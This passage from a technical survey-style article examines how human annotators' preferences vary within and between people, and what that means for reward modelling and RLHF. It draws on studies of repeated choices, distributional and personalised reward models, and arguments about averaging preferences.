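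Knowing which answers came from the same person thus adds information that anonymous comparisons lack. The impossibility result for average reward that Shirali and colleagues extended applies to anonymous comparisons.

### Letting people decline to choose

Asking annotators the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal what share of them are undecided, because an annotator who guesses afresh each time produces the same answers as one whose preference changes each time. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can measure this share by letting annotators decline to choose. The share who decline is α, and the share who choose the first response minus the share who choose the second is m. But one such answer per person gives no information about V, so a researcher needs both repeats and the option to decline to learn α, m and V.

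They confirmed this by simulating three kinds of question. In the first, the variation was mostly random, and a developer might average it out. In the second, annotators persistently disagreed, which might justify personalised responses. In the third, many annotators were undecided, which might call for further questions. The simulated choice probabilities were the same for all three kinds. A rule that used only forced choices did little better than chance at telling them apart. Adding only repeats or only the option to decline still left two kinds confused with each other, but with both, the rule reliably classified all three.

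If there is only one button for declining to choose, someone who sees no difference between two chocolate bars and someone torn between a chocolate bar and an apple might both press it. Saravanan and colleagues point out that telling ties apart from options that people can't compare requires a separate answer for each.

The assumption that undecided annotators pick each response half the time also matters. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer response A, 40% prefer response B and 20% have no preference. If the undecided annotators always pick A because it is longer, A wins 60% of the choices even though the people with a preference are evenly divided. Switching the responses' positions on the screen would correct for a habit of picking the one on the left, but not for a habit of picking the longer one.

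People who can decline to choose may still choose when they are indifferent. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of two to four lotteries, five times each. Participants could avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost, but they seldom did so, and they did so mainly when the choice was difficult. We should expect avoidance to be rare even if indifference is common, because someone who likes two lotteries equally loses nothing by picking either and so has no reason to pay to avoid the choice.

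About a quarter of the participants made all 75 decisions consistently with one stable ranking, and around half of those people were indifferent between at least two lotteries. Some apparent reversals could therefore be choices between options that the person ranked equally. But Dohmen and Gerasimou quote a 1959 warning by Davidson and Marschak that treating every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

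Their participants also became more consistent without any feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a ranking with no ties, nearly twice as many as in the first round. The repeated answers were therefore not independent draws from an unchanging distribution, although both the simplest wandering vector model and the half-gap rule assume they are.

### How to detect wandering weights

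Saravanan and colleagues count weights that change on every trial as transient variation. If every annotator draws weights from the same distribution each time, they all have the same average answer, so V is zero. For answers A and C, two different annotators disagree 46.9% of the time, and so does one annotator answering twice. V would also be zero if everyone had the same fixed weights and made independent errors. It is positive only if annotators differ in some lasting way, such as in their centroid vectors.

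Researchers can detect wandering weights by collecting several answers before the weights change. For example, they can ask each annotator to make all three comparisons among A, B and C. If each answer involves a fresh draw or an independent error, the probabilities 0.527, 0.841 and 0.624 imply that 21% of annotators will give cyclic answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas none will if one set of weights determines all three answers. Asking for a ranking of all three doesn't test this, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, but the frequencies of the rankings can show whether the same attributes affect several preferences at once.

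Correlations between choices on different questions provide a similar test without asking an annotator the same question twice. Suppose an annotator compares a warm answer with an equally accurate neutral one on each of two unrelated prompts. In the pure model with a mean weight on warmth of zero, the annotator chooses the warm answer half the time on each prompt. If the weights are the same for both choices, the choices always match, while choices with independent errors match only half the time.

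A third approach is to vary the delay before an annotator judges the same pair again. If the weights drift slowly, the annotator will choose differently more often after a week than after a minute. If the two answers differ only in warmth and the mean weight on warmth is zero, the probability that the two choices differ is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the weights on the two occasions.

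| Correlation between the weights on warmth | Probability of two different choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

Independent errors give the same reversal rate at any delay. Drift can also inflate the estimate of persistent disagreement, because a mood that lasts through both of an annotator's answers is counted as a lasting difference between people. If all annotators have the same distribution of weights, V should be zero. But if a researcher repeats the question while the correlation is still 0.9, two annotators disagree 50% of the time and the same annotator reverses their own answer only 14% of the time, which gives a V of about 0.71.

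None of these tests can show whether a temporary weight is a genuine preference. Someone who, for an hour, overestimates how much they care about warmth makes the same choices as someone who does care more about it for that hour. The tests can show that the variation comes from the weights and how long it lasts, but deciding whether it is a mistake requires another standard, such as what the person would choose after reflection.

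### Moral choices on different days

The most detailed repeated measurements come from hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger study's analysis included 52 people, who chose between the two patients in each of 60 pairs per session. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had already waited. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, three selected to be easy and three to be controversial.

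Participants picked their usual choice of patient at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same patient every time on all six pairs.

These figures make it possible to apply the half-gap rule to real choices. A person who picks their usual patient with probability s gives two different answers with probability 2s(1 − s), so the average and spread of s across participants determine how often people disagree with themselves. If everyone saw each pair 20 times, the published results imply roughly the following:

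| Controversial pair | Majority share | Disagreement between people | Disagreement within a person | Persistent disagreement, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 47% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 53% | 50% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 72% | 40% | 18% | 0.45 |

A little over half of the disagreement between people therefore persisted, at least over two weeks. The rest came from people changing their own answers. An even split in these data reflected both lasting differences between people and changes in individuals' answers.

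Slips seem to explain little of the inconsistency. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. They also didn't appear to be rushing, since they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (on one pair, 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). They were less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as we would expect if people find it harder to choose between options they value about equally. The number of differences between the patients mattered less, since one of the easy pairs differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

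Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*, and analysed the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and least consistent when different features favoured different patients.

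To see whether people's weights changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session, then measured how often two sessions' models made the same predictions, beyond chance. Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, although the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.12). This decline is better evidence of drift than differences between the models alone. With only 60 answers for eight features, fitted weights will differ between sessions even if the person's true weights stay the same, but there is no reason to expect that error to grow with the delay.

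People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Others kept using many features but changed how heavily they weighted them. Models trained on one session of these people's answers usually became less accurate over later sessions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell why a person changed.

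The kidney studies are not unusual in finding that people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

### Annotators who judge the same responses again

There is much less evidence about people who annotate language model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The scale allowed "about the same", so a changed answer was not always a reversal. The sample is small, but the result suggests many weak preferences will not last three days. The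 researchers tested their models only on pairs where an annotator had found one response "much better".

Subtracting this within-person rate from a rate of disagreement between people only makes sense if both come from the same questions and the same kind of annotators. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with one another 27.4% of the time, while these participants failed to repeat their own preference in 32% of comparisons. Applying the half-gap rule to those two rates would give a negative V, which is impossible for a variance.

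People do seem to differ persistently in a related task, judging how similar two responses are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate similarity, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Individual annotators were highly consistent, but different annotators often disagreed about whether two responses had similar meanings, with agreement of 0.329 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators may be less consistent about which response they prefer.

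The low rate of corrections in the kidney study is only weak evidence that slips are rare. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested 50 annotators for choice blindness by secretly swapping four of each annotator's choices, so that the response they had rejected appeared as the one they had chosen. Of the 50, 39 did not object to any of the swaps. If annotators can overlook a complete reversal of their choice, they may also overlook their own slips.

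### The memory problem

When people are asked the same question again, they remember their earlier answer and stick to it, a problem Carroll and De Soete raised about the celebrity comparisons. We then underestimate how much each person's choices vary, and so overestimate the persistent disagreement between people. Suppose everyone chooses at random, but copies their earlier answer 40% of the time. Two answers from the same person then differ only 30% of the time, while answers from two different people differ 50% of the time. The half-gap rule gives V = 0.4 when it should give zero.

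The kidney researchers tried to prevent this by hiding the repeated pairs among many others, swapping the patients' positions and shuffling the order of their features. A longer delay between repeats also helps people forget their earlier answers, but it gives their weights more time to drift. No single delay can avoid both problems, so the best design would use several delays and include different questions with similar trade-offs.

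Memory may be less of a problem with unfamiliar chatbot responses than with celebrities or politicians. The annotators who didn't notice that their choices had been swapped seem not to have remembered them well. But some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they realised.

### Why a third response helps

Even if each annotator answers only once, a researcher can learn more by showing them three responses instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies a model in which an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features and choices have the Gumbel errors of mixed logit. Suppose half of the annotators have weights β and the other half have weights −β. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, however strong or weak the groups' preferences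 are. The same is true of any distribution of weights that is symmetric about zero.

Adding a third response breaks this symmetry. Suppose annotators choose among a cold, a neutral and a warm response, with warmth −1, 0 and 1. Half of the annotators put a weight of b on warmth, and the other half put a weight of −b on it. The neutral response is both groups' second choice, and annotators in either group choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^b + e^−b).

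| Strength of taste, b | Share in any pairwise comparison | Neutral response's share of three | Share of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% | 48% |

The pairwise shares are the same in every row, but fewer annotators favour the neutral response as the groups' tastes become stronger. Annotators only need to name their favourite of the three.

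Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that this works for far more than two groups. If enough annotators each make one choice among three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of weights, under certain conditions. The responses' features must vary freely over some range around zero, and the responses an annotator sees must not depend on that annotator's weights. Extreme weights must also be rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it, as they are in a normal distribution.

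They tested the idea on simulated annotators who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. They used a method that sorts annotators into groups and trains a model for each group. Its accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% when annotators chose between two phrases, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. For the third personality, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with known personalities were 71% to 77% accurate, so the method was still far from the full recovery that the theorem guarantees with unlimited data.

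Another way to find an annotator's weights is to collect many comparisons from them, provided that the pairs differ in enough ways. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of different comparisons must grow with the number of features, which becomes impractical for a large reward model. Their argument also assumes that all of an annotator's answers come from a single set of weights, β, which is not true if the weights wander.

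Even with three-way choices, the researcher has to ask the same people more than once to distinguish stable disagreement from wandering weights.

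## How can a learner use the variation instead of averaging it away?

A learner can estimate a distribution of utilities instead of one score per response. Most methods that do this assume that each person has fixed weights and that variation comes from differences between people. They can adapt a chatbot to its user, but they cannot represent a user whose weights change from one trial to the next.

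### Scores with a spread

In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, the reward model outputs a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for each response. When an annotator chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] ).

The normal version is Thurstone's law with no correlation and a separate dispersion for each option. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also builds on this version. The categorical version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values, so the distribution can have any shape.

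The standard deviations are enough to fit the choices among the three chatbot answers. Suppose A has a mean of 1.79 and a standard deviation of 5.57, B has a mean of 1.41 and a standard deviation of 1, and C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives exactly the person's choice probabilities, which are 0.527 for A over B, 0.624 for A over C and 0.841 for B over C. This fit also ranks A above B, in agreement with the mean utilities, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not.

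The model fails when A is compared with a second warm answer, such as the earlier one at (0.9, 3). A wins this comparison 84% of the time, but the model predicts only about 51%. Fitting the two warm answers' inconsistent results against C requires a large standard deviation for both. Because the loss function treats the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws, the variation from their shared warmth doesn't cancel.

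Siththaranjan and colleagues use the spread to detect hidden context. They compute r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. A low value means something outside the data affects the choices. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 when they trained it on helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together, although nothing in its input indicated that the dataset mixed two criteria.

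They also tried ranking each response by the first percentile of its utility distribution, which penalises responses that would be very bad under one of the criteria. The table shows results for models trained on both kinds of comparison.

| Model | Ranked by | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
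| Mean and variance | First percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | First percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the caution, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when ranked by their means. Caution suits jailbreaks, where failing one criterion should be enough to reject a response, but it suits matters of taste less well. With the means and standard deviations above, the first percentiles are −11.2 for A, −0.9 for B and −2.3 for C, so ranking by first percentile would put A last, even though the person prefers it to B and C.

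The comparisons are anonymous, so the spread can reflect differences between people, changes within a person or both.

### Weights for each person

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support disappoints each user about half the time. Knowing who is asking would let the system give each user the answer they prefer.

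Their reward model has two parts. A neural network that everyone shares turns each response into a list of features φ(x,y), and each person h has a vector of weights w_h. The reward is the scalar product

r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y).

Training requires an anonymous annotator ID for each comparison. For a new person, the learner keeps the network fixed and estimates only that person's weights, using logistic regression on their comparisons.

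The first test used simulated annotators, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features. After seeing ten comparisons from a new annotator, it predicted that annotator's other choices about 70% of the time. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in a prompt. Another test replaced people with existing reward models trained on human data, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

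In this model the weights vary between people but not between trials, so personalisation doesn't correct a distortion that arises within one person. The 13-property annotators made no errors, since each always chose the response with the higher score. If a learner fitted the model to the person in the chatbot example, with accuracy and warmth as the features, it would run the same regression as the linear reward model and get the same weights, 1.41 on accuracy and −0.17 on warmth.

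How much knowing the user can help depends on how consistently each person chooses. Suppose half of users choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A system that doesn't know which user it is serving will match their choice half the time, while a system that knows the user can match it 90% of the time. If every user instead chose each response half the time, knowing the user wouldn't improve the match rate.

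Related methods differ mainly in how they find a new person's weights:

- *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) picks each new question according to how uncertain the current estimate is.
- *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a starting point from which a few comparisons are enough to reach a new user's weights.
- *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimates for individual annotators towards the group's.

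All three estimate one stable set of preferences per person. If the weights vary from trial to trial, more answers will make this estimate more precise but won't make it describe any single trial well.

Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on the error of a reward model that distinguishes between annotators. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different annotator. Such a dataset would contain only one answer from each annotator, so nobody could use it to tell stable disagreement between annotators from shifting weights within each annotator.

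### Both kinds of variation at once

Mixed logit, which *MixDPO* (2026) brings to the training of language models, also usually lets weights vary only between people. But *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* (2020) describes a version from transport economics, by Becker and colleagues, that has two covariance matrices, Ω_b for variation between people and Ω_w for variation across one person's choices.

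In the notation of the wandering vector model, each person's centroid m is drawn from N(μ, Ω_b), and the weights on each trial are drawn from N(m, Ω_w). Without option errors, and with d = a − b, the choice probability is

Φ( m·d / √(d'Ω_w d) ) for a known person,

Φ( μ·d / √(d'(Ω_b + Ω_w)d) ) for a randomly chosen one.

Anonymous comparisons depend only on the sum of the two matrices, so a learner needs several choices per person to separate them. Separating them matters a great deal for prediction. Suppose 80% of the variance in each weight in the chatbot example lies between people and 20% within them. The pooled probability of choosing A over B is still 52.7%, but someone whose average weights are 1 on accuracy and 0.9 on warmth would choose A 98% of the time, while someone with the same average on accuracy and −0.9 on warmth would choose it 3% of the time. If all the variance were within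 people, everyone would choose A 52.7% of the time.

*Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) cites evidence that tastes vary mostly between people, although allowing for variation within each person can improve the fit. Another study it cites found only a minor improvement. The paper also points out that the two-matrix model doesn't estimate a person's weights on each occasion, so it can't tailor a prediction to the moment. The paper's own model lets information about the situation shift the weights. A chatbot could do the same if, for example, a user tends to want a warmer tone when writing late at night.

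### Adapting from a few choices and their timing

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a list of their past choices. This avoids fitting new weights for each person. They prove that a simple transformer of this kind can remain wrong about some people no matter how many choices it reads.

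If choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed weights, and the pairs are varied enough, logistic regression recovers the weights from choices alone, so the data are sufficient. The simple transformer fails because it applies one fixed linear rule to everyone, but the relationship between weights and choices is nonlinear.

Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence starts at zero and drifts at a rate u, the utility difference between the options, with random noise added. The person chooses when the evidence reaches ½ or −½. If z is +1 for one option and −1 for the other, and t is the response time, then

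E[z] = tanh(u/2),  E[t] = tanh(u/2)/(2u).

Dividing the first by the second gives 2u, which is linear in the weights, so the network's linear rule can work.

| Data | Accuracy on new kinds of people, choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, simple transformer | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, GPT-2 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data came from 42 people, and the figures are for predictions from 16 earlier choices. Adding response times did not always help. On simulated people like those in the training data, it lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% for the simple transformer and from 92.5% to 90.5% for GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice. People who compare long chatbot answers also spend much of their response time reading.

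Each type of person has fixed weights in this model too. If u changes between trials, dividing the average choice by the average time gives twice an average of u that gives more weight to slow trials. People choose quickly when their momentary preference is strong, so strong preferences still get too little weight. The result also has the same sign as the majority choice, so it has the wrong sign when most choices favour the option with the lower mean utility.

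Response times could still help to identify wandering weights. Someone who is indifferent on every trial (u = 0) takes 0.25 time units on average to choose. Someone whose u is 3 on half the trials and −3 on the other half also splits their choices evenly, but takes only 0.15. So when someone's choices keep changing, quick responses would suggest shifting weights and slow ones would suggest indifference.

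### A set of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward function with a small set of reward functions whose weights sum to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward functions that favour one response equals the fraction of annotators who favour it. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer y to y′, the reward functions that score y higher should have a total weight of 0.7.

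An exactly calibrated set is computationally hard to find, but the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε provably grows only in proportion to 1/ε. A program builds the set one reward model at a time. The first model is trained on the vote shares, and each later one is trained on the errors that remain. After each addition, the program readjusts every model's share.

The experiments used sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets, three of which contained human judgements. Two to four reward models were enough to bring the calibration error below what any single one could achieve, and the gains tapered off at about six. But this comparison uses only which response a reward function scores higher, so a single function always predicts a vote of 100% to 0%. A Bradley-Terry model also uses the size of the score difference, and would predict a 70% share for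 a difference of 0.85. The result therefore doesn't show that a set predicts vote shares better than an ordinary reward model does.

Halpern and colleagues define the vote shares by differences between annotators. But they don't use annotators' identities, and a calibrated set could equally represent one person's moods. In the chatbot example, both of these mixtures of rankings match all three of the person's choice probabilities:

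| Ranking | First mixture | Second mixture |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| A, C, B | 15.9% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 9.7% | 25.6% |
| B, C, A | 37.6% | 21.7% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 15.9% |

Given all three answers, the person would choose A 52.7% of the time under the first mixture and 36.8% under the second, where they would choose B most often. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle such questions and suggest collecting rankings or choices from larger sets.

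A mixture of rankings can also produce cycles, which no single reward function can. Other methods handle cycles by learning the choice probability for each pair directly. Koriyama and Liang (2026) compare two of these in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. Nash learning looks for a mix of responses that people would prefer at least half the time over any other mix, while their method repeatedly moves from the current response to one that people tend to prefer to it. Both give the same result as ordinary reward-based training when a single score explains the preferences. Neither method shows whether a cycle comes from one person's changing moods or from combining several people's preferences.

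### Two labels from one annotator

Shirali and colleagues try to recover the average reward by correcting for the variation. They work with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO leaves out the curvature term in their expansion of the choice probability, described earlier. To include it, they need v, the variance across annotators of the reward difference between two responses. Anonymous comparisons can't determine v, but pairs of labels from the same annotator can. If q is the probability that a random annotator chooses the first response, and J the probability that the same annotator would choose it twice, then

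v ≈ (J − q²) / [logistic′(m)]²,

where m is the average reward difference and logistic′ is the slope of the logistic function. Nobody has to answer the same question twice. The researchers train a network on pairs of different questions that one person has answered, then use it to predict J for a repeated question.

The estimate can be rough. If half of annotators choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, J is 0.41 and q is 0.5, which gives v = 2.56. The true reward differences are 2.20 and −2.20, so the true variance is 4.83.

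Shirali and colleagues tried the correction only in a small simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, although the average reward was highest at two points on either side. The corrected version favoured those two points. Making the correction stronger than the theory suggests brought the result closer to the ideal.

The method assumes that rewards vary between people. If the weights are redrawn on each trial, J equals q², so the estimated variance is zero and the correction disappears. The method would account for wandering weights only if each annotator gave both answers before their weights changed.

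Shirali and colleagues can recover the average reward exactly by collecting one label from every type of user for each pair and keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for the first response rather than the second are the product of each type's odds, which equals e raised to the sum of the types' reward differences. For the medium and short summaries discussed earlier, the three groups' differences are 1, 1 and −3, which sum to −1. Medium wins 50.3% of all votes, but short wins 73% of the unanimous ones because its average reward is higher.

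The method discards 91% of the data, because the three groups agree on only 9% of occasions. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss for training a language model directly in this way must discard the disagreements. On a real dataset with simulated preferences about length, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained model's from 67.4% to 71.7%. The method can't be applied to one person's changing weights, because a researcher has no way to collect exactly one label from that person in each mood.

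### What should the learner aim at?

A learner that knew the whole distribution of a person's weights would still have to decide which option to aim for. It could aim for the one with the highest mean utility, the one the person chooses most often, the one they want at that moment, or the one they would choose after reflection.

The table compares these aims for answers A and B in two cases. In the first, the weights are normally distributed, as before. In the second, the weight on accuracy is always 1, while the weight on warmth is 0.5 on 80% of trials and −3 on the rest, so the person usually enjoys a warm tone but occasionally strongly dislikes it. In both cases, suppose the person would give accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of −0.1 after reflection, perhaps because they think a friendly tone makes them less critical.

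| Aim | Normal weights | Skewed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid | A (1 against 0.8) | B (0.8 against 0.4) |
| Majority choice | A (52.7%) | A (80%) |
| Momentary wish | A or B, depending on the trial | A or B, depending on the trial |
| Judgement after reflection | B (0.8 against 0.7) | B (0.8 against 0.7) |

When the weights are normally distributed, the centroid always ranks a pair the same way the majority does. But a Bradley-Terry reward model learns the Borda order, which may put B first.

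The value of following a person's momentary preferences also depends on whether those preferences count in full or are treated as errors. If they count in full, then in the normal case always giving A is worth 1 unit on average and always giving B is worth 0.8, but giving whichever answer the person wants at the time is worth 2.1. Finding out what the person currently wants then matters much more than deciding which answer is better on average. A system can find out by offering both answers, one of the uses Halpern and colleagues suggest for a set of reward functions. But if the changes in weight are errors around a true value of (1, 0), following the momentary preference is worth only 0.905, less than always giving A. The figure of 2.1 also assumes that utilities are comparable between trials, which choices don't show.

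The reflective judgement is the hardest to learn because it may differ from everything in the data. Here, the choice between A and B reverses if a person's considered weight on warmth is below −0.067, and no number of quick comparisons would reveal that weight. A researcher would have to ask people to reconsider their choices, and they might still change their minds the next day.

### The case for averaging

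Shirali and colleagues argue that if a single system must serve everyone, it should maximise a weighted average of people's rewards. They reason that choices determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining rewards is well defined only if it gives the same ranking whatever those constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, the only such rules are affine, meaning weighted sums of the individual rewards plus a constant.

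Suppose that person 1 gives rewards of 2 to option y and 0 to option y′, and person 2 gives 0 to y and 1 to y′. One alternative to averaging, the max-min rule, picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. If we add 10 to both of person 2's rewards, the lowest rewards are 2 for y and 0 for y′, so the rule picks y. If we instead add 10 to both of person 1's rewards, the lowest rewards are 0 for y and 1 for y′, so it picks y′. Neither addition changes anyone's choices, and the average reward for y stays half a unit higher than for y′.

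This argument rules out many alternatives but doesn't determine the weights in the average. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights, since treating people unequally needs a strong justification. But the Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of each person's rewards by assuming that everyone's choices contain the same amount of error. Someone who chooses erratically therefore gets small reward differences and has little influence on the average, however much they care.

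Averaging over one person's trials has the same problem. Doubling all the weights only on trials when the person likes warmth would change none of their choices, but it would move the centroid towards warmth. The wandering vector model rules this out only by assuming that the weights are normally distributed.

An average may also match nobody's considered view. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons describes an average annotator who, as *PEBS* points out, matches no real annotator. Averaging over one person's trials has the same weakness. In the chatbot example, the centroid is neutral about warmth, but the person's momentary weight on warmth is within 0.1 of zero on only 8% of trials. A chatbot that treated this person as indifferent to tone would nearly always be wrong about what they wanted at the time.

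Pooling does not avoid the decision about how to combine preferences either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that it yields a score that depends on the sampling, the assumed model of annotators and the loss, not a neutral "human preference". Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing the rule is a social and political decision, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. They also say that a system trained on the average reward should be treated as a tool for making decisions, not as a representation of what people collectively value.

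### Preferences that form when someone asks

Every aim except the momentary wish assumes that something stable lies behind people's choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes this. It places annotators' answers on a spectrum from stable preferences, through preferences that people construct when asked, to "non-attitudes", which are answers given by people with no opinion. Non-attitudes don't predict behaviour, correlate with answers to related questions or persist over time. Even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. A reward model trained on many such answers may learn the effects of question wording.

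The paper doesn't claim that all comparisons are like this. Choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract question, and many judgements probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

Constructed preferences pose a different problem for the wandering vector model than non-attitudes do. If people have no opinion, their answers to related questions should be uncorrelated, and there is no pattern for the model to explain. If they construct a preference by thinking of a few relevant considerations, the weights they give those considerations in the moment may affect several answers in a row. But the distribution of those weights depends partly on the question. Asking "Which answer is more useful?" might bring accuracy to mind, and asking "Which would you rather receive?" might bring tone to mind. Each wording would have its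 own centroid, and a researcher would have to decide which to treat as the person's values.

### Training annotators to fit the model

If the way researchers ask affects the answers, they could ask in a way that makes the answers fit their model better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle collects rewards on a grid. Participants learned how the game awards points and then compared pairs of short routes.

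The researchers tried to move them towards one of two preference models. Under the partial return model, people prefer the route that earns more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the route with the better decisions, even if it has not yet paid off. There were three kinds of intervention:

- Showing each route's points or regret on the screen brought choices significantly closer to the intended model in both cases. About 40 people took part in each condition.
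- Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked for both models, with ten people per condition. When participants then moved to a different game, the training still had a significant effect for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.
- Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards partial return, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead.

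Choices that fitted the model better usually led to better reward functions. However, after people were trained in the partial return model, their choices matched it more closely, but the reward functions learned from them performed worse than those learned from untrained people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their rewards without changing the rewards themselves. They could check this in the game because they had set the rewards. Nobody knows the true reward for a chatbot's answers, so nobody could tell whether training had helped annotators express their values or had replaced those values with the instructions. A good fit would also stop being evidence for the model. If a developer trained annotators to ignore tone, the person in the chatbot example would choose by accuracy alone, and a Bradley-Terry model would rank A, B and C correctly. But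 the choices would no longer show how much the person cares about warmth.

The researchers cite findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system. They conclude that comparisons are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. Their interventions do not change the randomness in choices, since all their preference models use the same logistic error and differ only in what people evaluate. To reduce wandering, a developer would have to keep the weights fixed, for example by asking about accuracy and warmth separately. Annotators would probably answer those questions more consistently, but someone would still have to decide how much each attribute should count.
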